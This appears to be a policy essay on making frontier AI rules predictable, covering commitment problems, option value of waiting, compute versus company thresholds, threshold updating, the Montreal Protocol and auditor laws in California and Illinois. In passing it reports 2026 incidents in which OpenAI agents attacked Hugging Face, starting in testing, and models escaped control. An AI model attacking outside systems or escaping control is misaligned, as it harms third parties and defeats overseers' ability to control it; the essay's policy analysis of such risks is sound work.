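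A government that is deeply uncertain about AI risk has good reason not to publish an exact threshold, but it should still name the dangers that people have already described. In 2024, California's SB 1047 counted a model acting without a user's request as a possible safety incident, two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A government that can't list the dangers can still say who will judge them and when, so that companies can plan around the date of a review even when nobody knows what it will find. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends reviewing controls on a fixed cycle, such as every six months, and choosing rules that would still work if AI progress slowed down or sped up.

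### Promises that are cheaper to break

Even a government that knew exactly how dangerous a model was might avoid committing itself. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government may later do better by breaking a promise that was worth making. In one of its examples, a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this and build, and the government pays for the dams.

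In a simplified version of their model, social welfare $S$ depends on a later policy $\pi$ and on what people did beforehand, $x$, because they expected that policy. When the time comes, $x$ is already fixed, and the government chooses the policy for which

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi}=0.$$

A government that could bind itself in advance would instead choose the policy for which

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\frac{dx}{d\pi}=0.$$

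The added term is the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier behaviour. The later government leaves it out because that behaviour is in the past. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness does not cause the problem, which remains even if everyone agrees on the goal and officials know exactly what their policies will do.

Now suppose that a government promises to block any dangerous model. A developer can build a careful model or a hasty one. Releasing the hasty model would bring the economy $50 billion but cause $35 billion of expected harm, a net gain of $15 billion. In billions of dollars, the outcomes are:

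| Developer builds | Government | Gain to society | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful model | Allows it | 30 | 6 |
| Hasty model | Blocks it | 0 | −5 |
| Hasty model | Allows it | 15 | 10 |

If the developer believes the promise, it builds the careful model, society gains $30 billion, and the government never has to block anything. But once a hasty model exists, blocking it would give up $50 billion to avoid $35 billion of harm, so the government does better by breaking its promise. The developer can work this out in advance, so it builds the hasty model, and society gains $15 billion instead of $30 billion.

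A vague threat might work better. If the developer thinks the chance of being blocked is $q$, it expects to earn $10-15q$ from the hasty model, which is less than 6 once $q$ exceeds about 27 per cent. The government therefore only has to keep the developer's estimate above that level. An honest statement of its intentions would bring the estimate down, so the government has a reason to say nothing definite. But this stops working after developers have watched officials back down a few times. The government could build a reputation for carrying out its threats by blocking a model. It would lose 15 once and gain 15 from every later developer that chose the careful model as a result, so two such developers would more than make up the loss. A minister who expects to leave office before those gains arrive has little reason to block the model.

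Many different groups could press a government to back down on AI restrictions. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, names oncologists, farmers, software developers and educators among those who would lose from restrictions on AI development, and doubts that any administration could sustain them indefinitely.

Some of the record fits this theory. The European Commission insisted that it would not delay the AI Act and then proposed a delay. The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic fits less well, since officials had not promised to take a model off the market but did so anyway, despite the obvious harm to its customers. In any case, Kydland and Prescott argued for rules rather than silence. Patents show that such rules can work. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but legislators protect the inventor anyway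 because otherwise fewer people would invent.

### When waiting pays

A government may also delay committing to a rule because it expects to know more later. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* applies Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of business investment to regulation. In this theory, delay is valuable when a decision is hard to reverse, its results are uncertain and the decision-maker can choose when to act. Regulation often meets these conditions, and it is hard to reverse because governments rarely repeal rules.

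Take a strict rule that costs the economy $10 billion a year and, if adopted now, stays for two years. There is a 30 per cent chance that the models it covers are dangerous, in which case they cause $40 billion of harm in each year without the rule. After the first year, everyone finds out whether they are dangerous. The expected costs, in billions of dollars, are:

| | Adopt now | Wait a year, then decide | Never adopt |
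|---|---|---|---|
| The rule can stop the harm in year two | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The harm can't be undone | 20 | 24 | 24 |

Waiting a year before deciding has an expected loss of 15, compared with 20 for adopting the rule now and 24 for never adopting it. The 15 consists of 12 in expected harm during the first year and 3 for the 30 per cent chance of needing the rule in the second year, when it would bring a loss of 10. A government that sees the choice as now or never will leave out the option of waiting and adopt the rule.

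In the lower row, harm that starts in the first year continues whatever the government does. For example, a developer might have published the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody can recall the copies. The option to regulate later is then worth nothing, and early adoption is the best choice. Waiting beats adopting now when the chance of danger is below 40 per cent in the upper row, but only when it is below 25 per cent in the lower row. Environmental economists have long studied this problem because nobody can restore an extinct species or a lost ice sheet. Traeger's *What's the Option?* describes how irreversible changes are hard to handle with ordinary cost-benefit analysis when people don't fully understand the consequences.

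Waiting also makes sense only if officials learn something in the meantime. If they know no more after a year, they will probably adopt the rule then anyway, since it costs 10 and the expected harm is 12. Waiting would then bring the total to 22, which is worse than acting at once. And if the government could cheaply repeal the rule after a year, adopting it now would cost only 13 in the upper row, less than waiting. So a rule with an expiry date can be better than no rule, provided the government lets it expire. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a forum post, warns that a temporary pause might become permanent, and compares it with Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

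Frontier AI rules have so far been easy to undo or delay. Biden's executive order lasted less than fifteen months, and EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties days before the first of them began. Fear of getting stuck with a bad rule is therefore a better argument against a detailed statute than against an executive order.

### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while spending whatever it takes to be able to regulate well later. That means collecting reports from developers, protecting whistleblowers, testing models and hiring experts. Their argument assumes there is a real chance that, within ten years, AI will transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that nobody knows what form this will take. It also assumes that some government oversight is inevitable and that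 building the institutions for it takes years. Given these stakes, they would accept a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money spent on any particular measure. At those odds, a measure costing $1 billion is worthwhile if success would bring more than $20 billion.

Officials with new tools may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock respond that most of their measures supply information rather than power, and they deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government apparently used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company.

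A different objection matters more for predictability. After Bullock (2026) summarised the idea in the newsletter AI Frontiers, one reader liked the separation between building capacity and deciding when to use it, but thought the decision was harder. Another replied that the strategy assumes governments will know when to act. Until a government says what would make it act, every option it keeps open creates risk for others. For example, a developer deciding whether to spend six months on safeguards learns very little from hearing that an agency has hired excellent testers.

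Britain has come closest to trying this strategy. Winter and Bullock estimate that its AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, yet ministers have never said which test result would lead to a law. Winter and Bullock also suggest if-then rules, so a government following this strategy could still announce a trigger while building the capacity to act on it.

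### What officials can't see

Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and much of what officials know comes from the developers. If an agency announced a threshold but couldn't measure whether a model had crossed it, companies would in effect decide that themselves, so the agency may prefer not to announce one.

Koonin compares AI with nuclear weapons. A state that wants a bomb needs uranium or plutonium and large plants, which inspectors can visit and satellites can see. Even biological weapons leave some traces, because companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences. By contrast, Koonin writes, nobody looking from outside could tell a 70-billion-parameter model in training on a rented cluster from a weather forecast. That is a fair description, but a model that size isn't very large. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>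 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold. The biggest training runs use so many chips that officials can find the building, but they can't see from outside what the chips are doing or what the finished model can do.

Governments also struggle to hire people who could find out. Winter and Bullock note that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, that American hiring procedures are outdated, and that EU institutions face pressure to balance nationalities among their staff. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the Commerce Department's testing centre at least $84 million a year. That is slightly more than Heim and Koessler's estimate of the computing cost of a single training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

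Lack of expertise seems to explain poor rules better than it explains missing ones. If it were the main cause of unclear positions, the best-equipped governments should have the clearest ones, but they don't. Britain has the strongest civilian testing body but no frontier AI law. The US National Security Agency is presumably as good as anyone at judging hacking ability, yet the threshold it works with is secret. The EU has by far the most detailed public rules, though its AI Office has a small safety staff. These cases are too few to prove much, and the EU could write detailed rules partly because it left the hardest judgements to companies.

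### Texts that both sides can sign

Vagueness can also hold a coalition together, as it did for the factions behind Executive Order 14409. Both sides of a dispute can support a text that leaves the question open, because each may think it 70 per cent likely that its own reading will prevail. Those estimates can't both be right, but neither side has to find out which is wrong until someone must decide a real case.

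Companies can have their own reasons to like an unclear government position, since a large developer with good access to officials may be able to influence what the government decides. But companies don't always gain from vagueness. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code partly because of legal uncertainty, and any developer planning a costly training run would like to know whether it can sell the resulting model.

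Rivalry between states also makes governments reluctant to state clear positions. Koonin argues that countries keep international agreements while compliance is easy and abandon them when it becomes hard, and he cites the repeated failure to meet promises on greenhouse gases. He expects AI agreements to be weaker still, because a country that held back could lose military power as well as income, and a closed state could cheat without anyone noticing. A government that believes this will not want to announce the point at which it would halt its own companies. However, California published rules despite being home to most of the leading AI companies, and the EU did so despite its fear of falling behind. Their rules mostly require disclosure and risk management, which put a country at much less of a disadvantage in a race than a promise to stop would.

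### Should governments regulate such a technology at all?

The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason for governments to stay out altogether. He argues that regulation works best when it responds to concrete examples of things going wrong rather than broad fears, and when the technology is stable, because rules tend to block change. He thinks AI is a poor fit on both counts. He adds that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year, so ever more companies and countries will be able to afford powerful systems. A regulator trying to control a given level of ability would have to watch more of them each year, and its reach could keep expanding because no clear line separates AI from other software. Hanson puts the annual fall between threefold and thirtyfold, so nobody could predict how large the regulator would have to become.

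Hanson also thinks that people learn to control things mainly by trying to control examples of them, so preventing powerful AI would also prevent people from learning to control it. In the two-year example, everyone would discover the truth whether or not the rule was in force. If Hanson is right, a strict rule would delay that discovery, which strengthens the case for waiting.

People who think the risk can't wait reply that he is weighing clumsy regulation against an ordinary harm. Society usually handles new dangers by letting victims sue, but a company can't compensate anyone for the end of civilisation, and no victim would be left to sue it. They also argue that companies in a hurry make careless mistakes, so slowing them down would help even without a scientific breakthrough. *AI pause the case for ASAP* challenges the usual reasons for pausing later, including that today's models aren't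 dangerous yet and that the public will tolerate only a few months of pause, which governments should save for when they matter most.

Hanson concedes that a bad enough problem can justify an unreliable remedy, so the dispute is mostly about how likely the disaster is and whether anyone could undo it. The incidents of 2026 weaken one part of his case, because regulators now have concrete examples of models escaping control, but they don't weaken his point about rapid change. His argument doesn't support vagueness, because a government persuaded by it could announce that it will not regulate frontier models and will leave injured parties to the courts. That policy would be easy to predict, but none of the four governments has announced it.

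### Telling ignorance from interest

Officials can leave a position unclear because they don't know what to do or because they would rather not say. A request for more evidence could come from either motive. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that in the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, such requests served to delay regulation and protect the industry. Chatham House, a British research institute, advises policymakers to ask whose interests an assumption serves. That question is useful, but almost every delay benefits somebody, even when officials genuinely need more time.

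Ignorance can explain why a government hasn't set a number for a dangerous level of hacking ability. It can't explain why the government says nothing about procedure, which officials choose themselves, or about a document they have already shown to some companies. The American framework leaves out both, which looks more like a choice than a gap in knowledge. That choice may still have been defensible, because the public also has an interest in protecting a secret test.

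A government that is waiting for evidence should also be trying to collect it, and should be able to say what it is looking for. Britain is collecting evidence through its Institute but has not said what evidence it is looking for. Anonymous sources claimed that ministers held back to stay close to Washington, which would explain this omission if true.

Early drafts and internal advice would be stronger evidence of why a position is unclear than ministers' public statements. They might show that officials agreed on a threshold and removed it after a company or a foreign government complained, which would mean the vagueness served someone's interest. Or the government's own testers might have argued for months about what a score meant and never agreed, in which case the government really didn't know.

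## Proposals to keep coverage and triggers up to date

Even a government willing to commit to a rule has to write one that will still cover the right developers in a few years, when training is cheaper and methods have changed. It could regulate companies instead of models, tie its threshold to the leading models, or revise the threshold on a schedule.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Alder leads the field, and Birch is its closest rival. Both have models that hack well enough to worry a government, although Birch's are only just good enough. Cedar makes general-purpose models for film studios. Elm is an online retailer with a large research budget and mediocre models. Dogwood is a small cybersecurity firm that adopts new training methods quickly.

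| Developer | Yearly AI research budget now | In two years | Operations used to train its largest model now | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $20 billion | $80 billion | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Birch | $5 billion | $10 billion | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Cedar | $600 million | $600 million | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Elm | $2 billion | $2 billion | 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
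| Dogwood | $200 million | $200 million | 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Cedar, Elm and Dogwood keep the same budgets, but their money buys more computing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of operations hardware delivers per dollar will grow about 1.3-fold a year, or 1.7-fold over two years. Alder's training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the largest runs.

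Suppose that training methods also become three times as efficient each year. In two years, Dogwood's model will be about as able as one trained today with 9 × 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or 5.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, operations. That is slightly more than Birch uses now, so Dogwood's model will be dangerous too. Cedar and Elm don't train their models to hack, and those models stay harmless. An ideal rule would therefore cover Alder and Birch now and add Dogwood in two years. The actual designs would cover these companies:

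| Rule | Covers now | Covers in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold: more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Alder, Birch, Cedar | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm |
| Company-based: research budget above $1 billion | Alder, Birch, Elm | Alder, Birch, Elm |
| Relative: more than a tenth of the largest training run so far | Alder, Birch | Alder |
| Revised: 10<sup>26</sup> now, then 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> plus a hacking test | Alder, Birch, Cedar | Alder, Birch, Dogwood |

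### Regulating the company

The company-based rule in the table comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on computing.

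A rule based on spending still works when training methods change, because every method costs money. Under a computing threshold, someone has to decide whether to count a failed run that the developer restarted, or the operations that produced artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect lawyers to face harder questions. If a model keeps learning while people use it, is every answer it gives part of its training? If a large model discovers a much cheaper design, is a small model built to that design regulated as the large one is? Lawmakers could settle these questions, but two states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to argue for whichever answer kept them below the threshold.

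A company-based law also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, so it is often unclear when the result becomes a different model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could instead report regularly on any major new abilities in its systems. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability, whatever it called the product.

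They compare AI developers with banks. American regulators assess drugs one at a time, because what a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug more dangerous. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so many bank rules depend on the bank's size. AI developers have similar weaknesses that no test of a single model would reveal. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems that monitor for danger. A law that covered the company could also cover its testing, where the attack on Hugging Face began and where the EU's rules may not apply.

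The design would miss Dogwood, whose budget stays at a fifth of the threshold while its model becomes dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the leaders, and say they have no very good answer for that case. They argue that strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation, so they put more weight on strengthening infrastructure against attack. Their sample text would also exclude a firm that built only specialised biological models, however much it spent, because the text covers only research aimed at a wide range of intellectual tasks.

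Elm has the opposite complaint, since it would face the same duties as Alder for models that endanger nobody. It might try to avoid them by splitting its research among three subsidiaries that each spent about $670 million. American law has long dealt with this tactic. Bank regulators ask whether the same people control several companies, and labour law can treat closely integrated firms as one employer. SB 53 already adds affiliates' revenue together. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious among so few companies, which is probably true of subsidiaries. Elm could more easily avoid the duties by paying an independent start-up to build its models, so the law would also have to count research that a company commissions.

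In April 2025, Arnold and Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI commented on the draft report of Governor Newsom's working group (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025). They preferred compute thresholds to company-based ones for the time being, because the danger comes from the models, and the companies that make them vary a great deal. They argued that compute still tracks ability even when models spend longer on each answer, because a model with more training tends to do better than one with less when both use the same amount of compute per answer. That is true on average, but it doesn't help with Dogwood, which uses less compute than Elm but has the more dangerous model.

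Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss combining the two kinds of trigger. A law that applied to any company passing either threshold would cover every company in the example except Dogwood, which is below both. A law that required passing both would cover Alder and Birch now and Elm in two years.

The company-based rule is the easiest of the designs for a developer to predict. Alder knows its own budget a year ahead, and no rival can change that budget. A citizen or foreign government would find the rule harder to predict, because published accounts seldom separate spending on general-purpose AI from spending on other research.

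### Thresholds that follow the leading models

A fixed computing threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI counted the first known model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Its median projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 80 by the start of 2028. A threshold that rises with the largest training run covers far fewer, as Epoch AI's three scenarios for 2030 show:

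| Scenario | Total above 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2030 | Released in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment stalls | 61 | 3 |
| Recent trends continue | 235 | 11 |
| Investment booms and spreads | 528 | 56 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a running total and the second covers a single year. Epoch AI also counts only notable models and leaves out versions that differ only in later training, so a regulator might face more models than the table shows. But the median figure for the relative threshold grows by only about 11 per cent a year. An agency could hire enough people to study 11 models closely, but with 235 it would probably only be able to check paperwork.

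In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes that Congress have the Commerce Department's testing centre write a definition of frontier AI that changes as the field advances and is based on abilities relevant to the danger instead of compute. This would avoid treating two equally able models differently because one took more compute to train. But it would require a test that everyone trusted, and METR's three very different scores for one OpenAI model show that such a test is still far off. The table uses compute because it makes the arithmetic easier.

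If $C_{\max}$ is the compute of the largest run so far, the threshold is $C_{\max}/10$. When the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, a model that was once the biggest in the world falls below the threshold after

$$t=\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 4.6}\approx 1.5\text{ years}.$$

The model is no less dangerous by then, though society may have had time to prepare for it.

This affects Birch differently. In two years it will train with six times as much compute as it does now, and its model will be more capable than any that exists today. But Alder will have reached 4 × 10<sup>28</sup>, so the threshold will be 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> and Birch will be below it. If Alder instead stopped at 2 × 10<sup>28</sup>, the threshold would be 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> and the rule would cover Birch. To know whether it will be covered, Birch has to forecast the largest training run of a competitor that keeps its plans secret.

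A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by announcing a threshold each January that held for the whole year. Developers often plan training runs more than a year ahead, so the law could go further and base the threshold on the largest run from two years earlier. Birch could then work out today that the threshold in two years would be 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, because Alder's current run is 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>. The rule would cover Alder and Birch but not the other three, so it would still miss Dogwood. It would also cover more models than a threshold without the delay, because it would always lag the largest run by two years. The regulator would also need the power to make Alder disclose the size of its run.

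Rules that adapt better are generally harder to predict, unless the law also fixes how they will adapt. The two-year delay makes the threshold somewhat less accurate but lets developers calculate it in advance. However, a formula can only follow something that officials can measure. For anything else, somebody has to make a judgement, and the law can only fix who makes it, when, and within what limits.

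### Revising the number on a schedule

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act makes the Commission responsible for updating the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a binding measure that it writes and that the Parliament or the member governments can block but not rewrite. This is much quicker than passing new legislation, but the article sets no date for a review. It mentions two reasons for a change, but better algorithms point to a lower threshold and more efficient hardware to a higher one.

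The Commission has had trouble using this power. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that officials would brief governments on an update in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months.

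All five invented developers are above 10<sup>25</sup>, which is still the threshold, although Cedar and Elm could try to show that their models pose no systemic risk. If the threshold rose to 10<sup>26</sup>, Elm would not need to do this for now. The change would also exempt Dogwood two years before its model becomes dangerous, and a regulator looking only at current models would see no reason to object.

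SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to change the law's definitions, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that only the Legislature can adopt the changes. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after that. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the definitions the department must review: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". An earlier draft of the bill, described in a California Assembly committee's analysis, would have let the attorney general redefine a large developer by regulation. The Assembly later replaced that power with the department's annual report.

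New California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a change recommended this winter would probably not bind anyone before 2028. This delay gives developers plenty of warning, but it also means the rule is always out of date. Maldonado notes that New York and Illinois have adopted California's threshold, so changing it might also leave the states with different thresholds.

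Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because without it a law will by default stop covering what its drafters intended. They say that the only updates the final SB 1047 allowed were adjustments for inflation, which is true of its cost test but not of its computing thresholds.

Arnold and Bernardo identify three obstacles to updating. Companies fear sudden changes that upset their plans, legislators fear that an agency will use its power to regulate things they never meant to cover, and the agency may not know enough to choose a sensible threshold. Regular reviews with fixed procedures and timetables would help companies plan, and money, data and outside experts would help the agency choose thresholds. Arnold and Bernardo recommend addressing legislators' fear with a purpose clause, which limits what an update may do. The clause could let an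 agency extend the law only to models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. It could also require the agency to leave out models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk".

No computing threshold can cover Dogwood without also covering Elm and Cedar, which use more compute. With such a purpose clause, the agency could lower the threshold to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> at Dogwood's review, but it would have to release Elm and Cedar from the rules once it was confident that their models were harmless. This is why the last row of the table adds a hacking test. Arnold and Bernardo also favour using compute as the first filter and then testing ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law covers only companies known to have dangerous models, developers will avoid looking for danger. The law would therefore have to require the test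 for every developer above the computing threshold, and someone other than the developer should probably run it.

The drawback is that Dogwood can't be sure today that the agency will choose 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, or exactly what the test will measure. It still knows when the review will happen, and that the agency may extend the rules to firms like it only if their models have become dangerous.

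A legislature can also force a decision with a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. This deals with officials who keep putting off a review, but it favours people who want no rule, because they only have to block renewal. The US ban on assault weapons ended this way in 2004, when Congress did not renew it. A safer version would let only the rule's numerical threshold expire and set the replacement in advance. For example, the threshold could halve every two years unless the agency published reasons for a different figure. Developers could then plan for a known default, and a rule would stay in place if legislators or officials were deadlocked.

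### How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits

In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The original treaty text, published by the UN Environment Programme as *Article 2*, froze each country's use of CFCs at its 1986 level. Use then had to fall to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. The countries could cancel the last cut only by a two-thirds majority that also represented at least two-thirds of the world's CFC use, so a deadlock would have left the stricter limit in place.

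The article also set out how to adjust the limits. Scientists and other experts first assess the evidence. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposal to every government at least six months before the meeting where they will vote on it. The countries try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the original text, that majority also had to represent at least half of the world's use of the chemicals. No parliament has to ratify the adjustment, which normally takes effect six months after governments receive formal notice. It binds every party to the treaty, including those that voted against it.

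The parties soon used this procedure. In London in 1990, they replaced the 50 per cent limit on CFCs with zero, and the adjusted text in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium commits them to a 1992 review aimed at speeding up the schedule. At that review, in Copenhagen, they moved the end of CFC production in developed countries from 2000 to 1996. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties from September 1993, ten months after the meeting. A chemical company could not have known in 1987 that it would have to stop so soon, but it knew who would decide and on what evidence, and that at least a year would normally pass between a formal proposal and a new limit.

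Agreed measurements made all this much easier. The treaty gives each chemical an ozone-depleting potential $p_i$, which compares the damage from a tonne of it with the damage from a tonne of a common CFC. For each group of chemicals, a country's controlled amount is

$$L=\sum_i q_i\,p_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the number of tonnes of chemical $i$. Countries report their figures under a separate article, listed in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. They could argue about how fast to cut without arguing about what they were cutting, since a tonne of CFC destroys as much ozone in one year as in another. When scientists refined an estimate, the parties could simply change $p_i$. According to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, they lowered the value for the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6 in 1995, so 1,000 tonnes counted as 600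 instead of 700.

An AI regulator would like to adjust a computing threshold in the same way, lowering it as training becomes more efficient so that it always marks the same level of ability. But Epoch AI reports estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so two years after setting a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, a regulator could justify lowering it to anywhere from about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Dogwood's future model is above both figures, but hundreds of harmless models might lie between them. Even a perfect estimate would only keep the threshold at the same level of ability, and there is no agreement on how much danger a given level of ability brings.

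The treaty succeeded partly because of measurement and partly because chemical companies found substitutes for CFCs that cost less than they had feared. A developer told to stop training larger models has no obvious substitute. Governments could still copy some of the treaty's procedure, such as the year's warning, the strict default, and the separation between adjusting a limit and adding a new chemical. New chemicals have been added through amendments, which bind only the countries that ratify them. An AI statute could let an agency adjust the threshold for hacking every year but leave it to the legislature to add a danger that the law doesn't mention. Developers would then know which parts of the law could change quickly.

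The countries also made the voting rule harder to change than the limits. They could tighten a limit within months, but changing who decided the limits required ratification. A formal amendment, in the text published by UNEP, removed the requirement that a majority represent half of the world's use, which had given the largest users strong influence. It instead required separate majorities of the developing countries and of the rest.

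## Proposals for independent auditors and verifiers

Someone has to write the hacking test that separates Dogwood from Elm, run it, and replace it once it stops working. Legislatures are too slow for this work, agencies struggle to hire the experts it requires, and developers have an interest in the result. Several proposals, and new laws in California and Illinois, give some of the work to independent auditors.

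### Regulatory markets

The most ambitious proposal is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The government would set only the result it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. These regulators would write the detailed requirements, check that developers comply and penalise those that don't. Each developer would choose a regulator and pay for its services. In an earlier version of the idea, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the government would license several regulators in each field. They could compete for customers by offering cheaper or faster tests, but not easier ones that fall short of the public goal.

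This moves most of the specification problem from the legislature to the private regulator. Suppose a statute requires only that no model let an amateur take down a power grid. If a new training method makes Dogwood's small model dangerous, Dogwood's regulator can rewrite its tests within weeks, without a legislative vote. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark, adds the hope that competing regulators would discover new ways of governing with the help of AI, because AI agents could let a small team do far more work.

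The government would still have two tasks. It must decide which developers need a private regulator, and if it uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, nobody will test Dogwood's model. It must also find out whether the private regulators are achieving the required result. For self-driving cars, it could count crashes. But if the required result is a chance of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 per developer per year, the government would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe from one developer, or 300 years from ten, to be 95 per cent confident from experience alone. In the meantime, officials would have to judge the private regulators by their methods, so they would still need to know a good test from a bad one. Hadfield and Clark don't expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances, and catastrophic risk looks like one of the harder cases.

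### California's voluntary verifiers

California's SB 813 began close to this idea. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025, and Plural Policy's *SB 813* still shows its original title, "Multistakeholder regulatory organizations". These organisations would have certified AI systems, and according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, certification might have protected developers in lawsuits over certified models. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) shows that by January 2026 the bill called them "independent verification organizations" and put a new state commission in charge. The commission would have published a minimum standard for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

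Governor Newsom signed a much more limited law on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not create a commission. Instead, it gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating verifiers. The agency must consider whether verifiers have enough technical staff, manage their conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. Organizations applying to be verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods, as in a regulatory market. But the law does not set results that verifiers must achieve or require developers to hire one.

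A certificate no longer protects anyone from liability. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Oddly, the clause refers to the performance of the audit, not its result. A developer that failed an audit and released its model anyway could presumably cite the clause, though its opponent would then want to show the court what the auditor found.

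Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, it bars anyone who is not on a public register from selling or conducting an audit of an AI company's controls for complying with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor registers by paying a fee and describing its credentials and methods, and doesn't have to pass an exam. The register must carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse anyone on it. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". They give their reports to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish them. State officials estimated that an earlier version of the law would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

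The legislature also weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act largely copies California's SB 53, including its thresholds, but it also requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins calls this the first such requirement in the United States. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and up to $3 million for later ones.

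The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor unredacted access to all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports any material deviation from the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

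As under SB 53, each company writes its own promises, so a company that promised little and did what it promised would get a clean report. The specification problem therefore stays with the company rather than moving to the legislature or the auditor.

| | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | No | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer |
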